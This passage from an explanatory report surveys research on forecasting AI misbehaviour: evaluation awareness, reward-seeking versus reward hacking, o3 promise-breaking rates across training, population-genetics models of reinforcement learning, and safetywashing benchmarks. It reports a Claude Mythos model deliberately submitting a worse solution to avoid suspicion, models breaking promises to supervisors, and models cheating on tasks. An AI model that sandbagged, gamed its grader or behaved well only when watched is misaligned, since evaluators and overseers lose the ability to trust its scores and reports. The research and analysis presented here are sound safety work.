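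Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Nobody has shown that such suspicion explains the falling rates of misbehaviour in Anthropic's sandbox tests.

Counting only the suspicions a model writes down would understate the problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. The paper also describes a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers to a task and deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious.

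More realistic tests would help, but developers would have to keep improving them as models got better at detecting details. Rates from older tests and newer, more convincing ones should not be plotted on the same curve, so improving the tests can measure each model better but make the trend across models harder to read.

### Looking for regularities in training

In May 2026 the safety organisation Apollo Research moved its main effort away from testing current models. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) explains that such tests cannot show what the next generation will do. The organisation now studies how trends such as more reinforcement learning shape behaviour. If the link between training and misbehaviour is regular enough, a forecaster could predict a model's misbehaviour from its planned training instead of extending a line through past models.

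Much of this work concerns reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader would reward and acts on that. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward through actions its designers did not intend. A model that considers faking its test results, but decides against it because a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking without reward hacking. It behaves well in this case, but might not if it thought nobody was checking.

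Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, devised a way to measure this without telling the model what the grader rewards, since a model might recognise such a statement as a test. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and in the other's these preferences were reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

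| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later model was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. The reversed preferences matter because, if the documents had mentioned only the grader, a model trying to please its developers might have assumed that they wanted what the grader wanted.

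The team found a similar rise in a test of harmless coding habits, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. The preference changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, which makes it less likely that the rise occurred simply because later versions absorbed the documents better.

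The upward trend was stronger on some tasks than others, and it comes from a single training run. vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, and Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce reward-seeking. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that every model becomes more reward-seeking as reinforcement learning continues.

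In theory, variety matters because a trick that works in one training environment earns rewards only there, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn rewards in all of them. *Physics of RL* builds a toy model on this idea. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to take over, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents a more general framework and checks it on several training pipelines. The framework measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and predicts that more varied training at the same compute favours strategies that work across environments.

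That prediction is awkward for developers, because Amodei expects the same variety to make reinforcement learning generalise. If both predictions are right, the training that spreads useful skills to new tasks may also spread the tendency to please graders.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) takes a similar approach with an equation from population genetics. It starts from how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. In the simplest such equation, the odds of a behaviour grow or shrink by a constant factor in each period of training. A behaviour found in 1% of answers, whose odds double every 100 steps, would appear in 56% after 700 steps. If the reward function punished the behaviour so that its odds halved every 100 steps instead, it would appear in fewer than one answer in 10,000. A measurement taken before reinforcement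 learning is therefore not enough to predict how common a behaviour will be afterwards.

Beam fitted one constant in its equation to a single training run, then predicted how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79, so the predictions accounted for about 62% of the variation. The equation also correctly predicted that changes to the reward would suppress some misbehaviour.

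This is more useful to a developer than a trend over time because it predicts the effect of changing the reward. But it predicts gains in the reward the developer measures. If a model finds a way to cheat that the grader cannot detect, the forecast could be right about its score but wrong about its honesty. A behaviour that never appears before reinforcement learning is also hard to forecast this way, since it has no starting frequency to put into the equation.

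### Safety scores that follow capability

Some safety scores improve predictably with scale, but that may be because they measure general capability rather than safety. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study by Ren and colleagues, compared scores on safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models. Many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with both capability and training compute. A test of whether a model gives false answers, for example, partly measures how much the model knows. A developer could raise such a score by training a larger model and report the gain as progress on safety without having done any safety work.

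Ren and colleagues want safety research to focus on goals that researchers can separate empirically from general capability. A benchmark that mostly reflects the common factor behind other test scores is fairly easy to forecast from compute, but the forecast adds little to what a capability index already provides. Benchmarks that scale does not predict would add information, but forecasting them requires knowing how the developer will train the model.

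Gray Swan's tracker could have the same weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the strongest public models, and they may cheat less partly because they can finish more tasks honestly. Ability cannot fully explain low cheating rates, since GPT-5.6 Sol was a leading model when METR caught it cheating so often. Testing models on tasks that none of them can complete honestly would help separate ability from willingness to cheat, because strong and weak models would have the same incentive to cheat.
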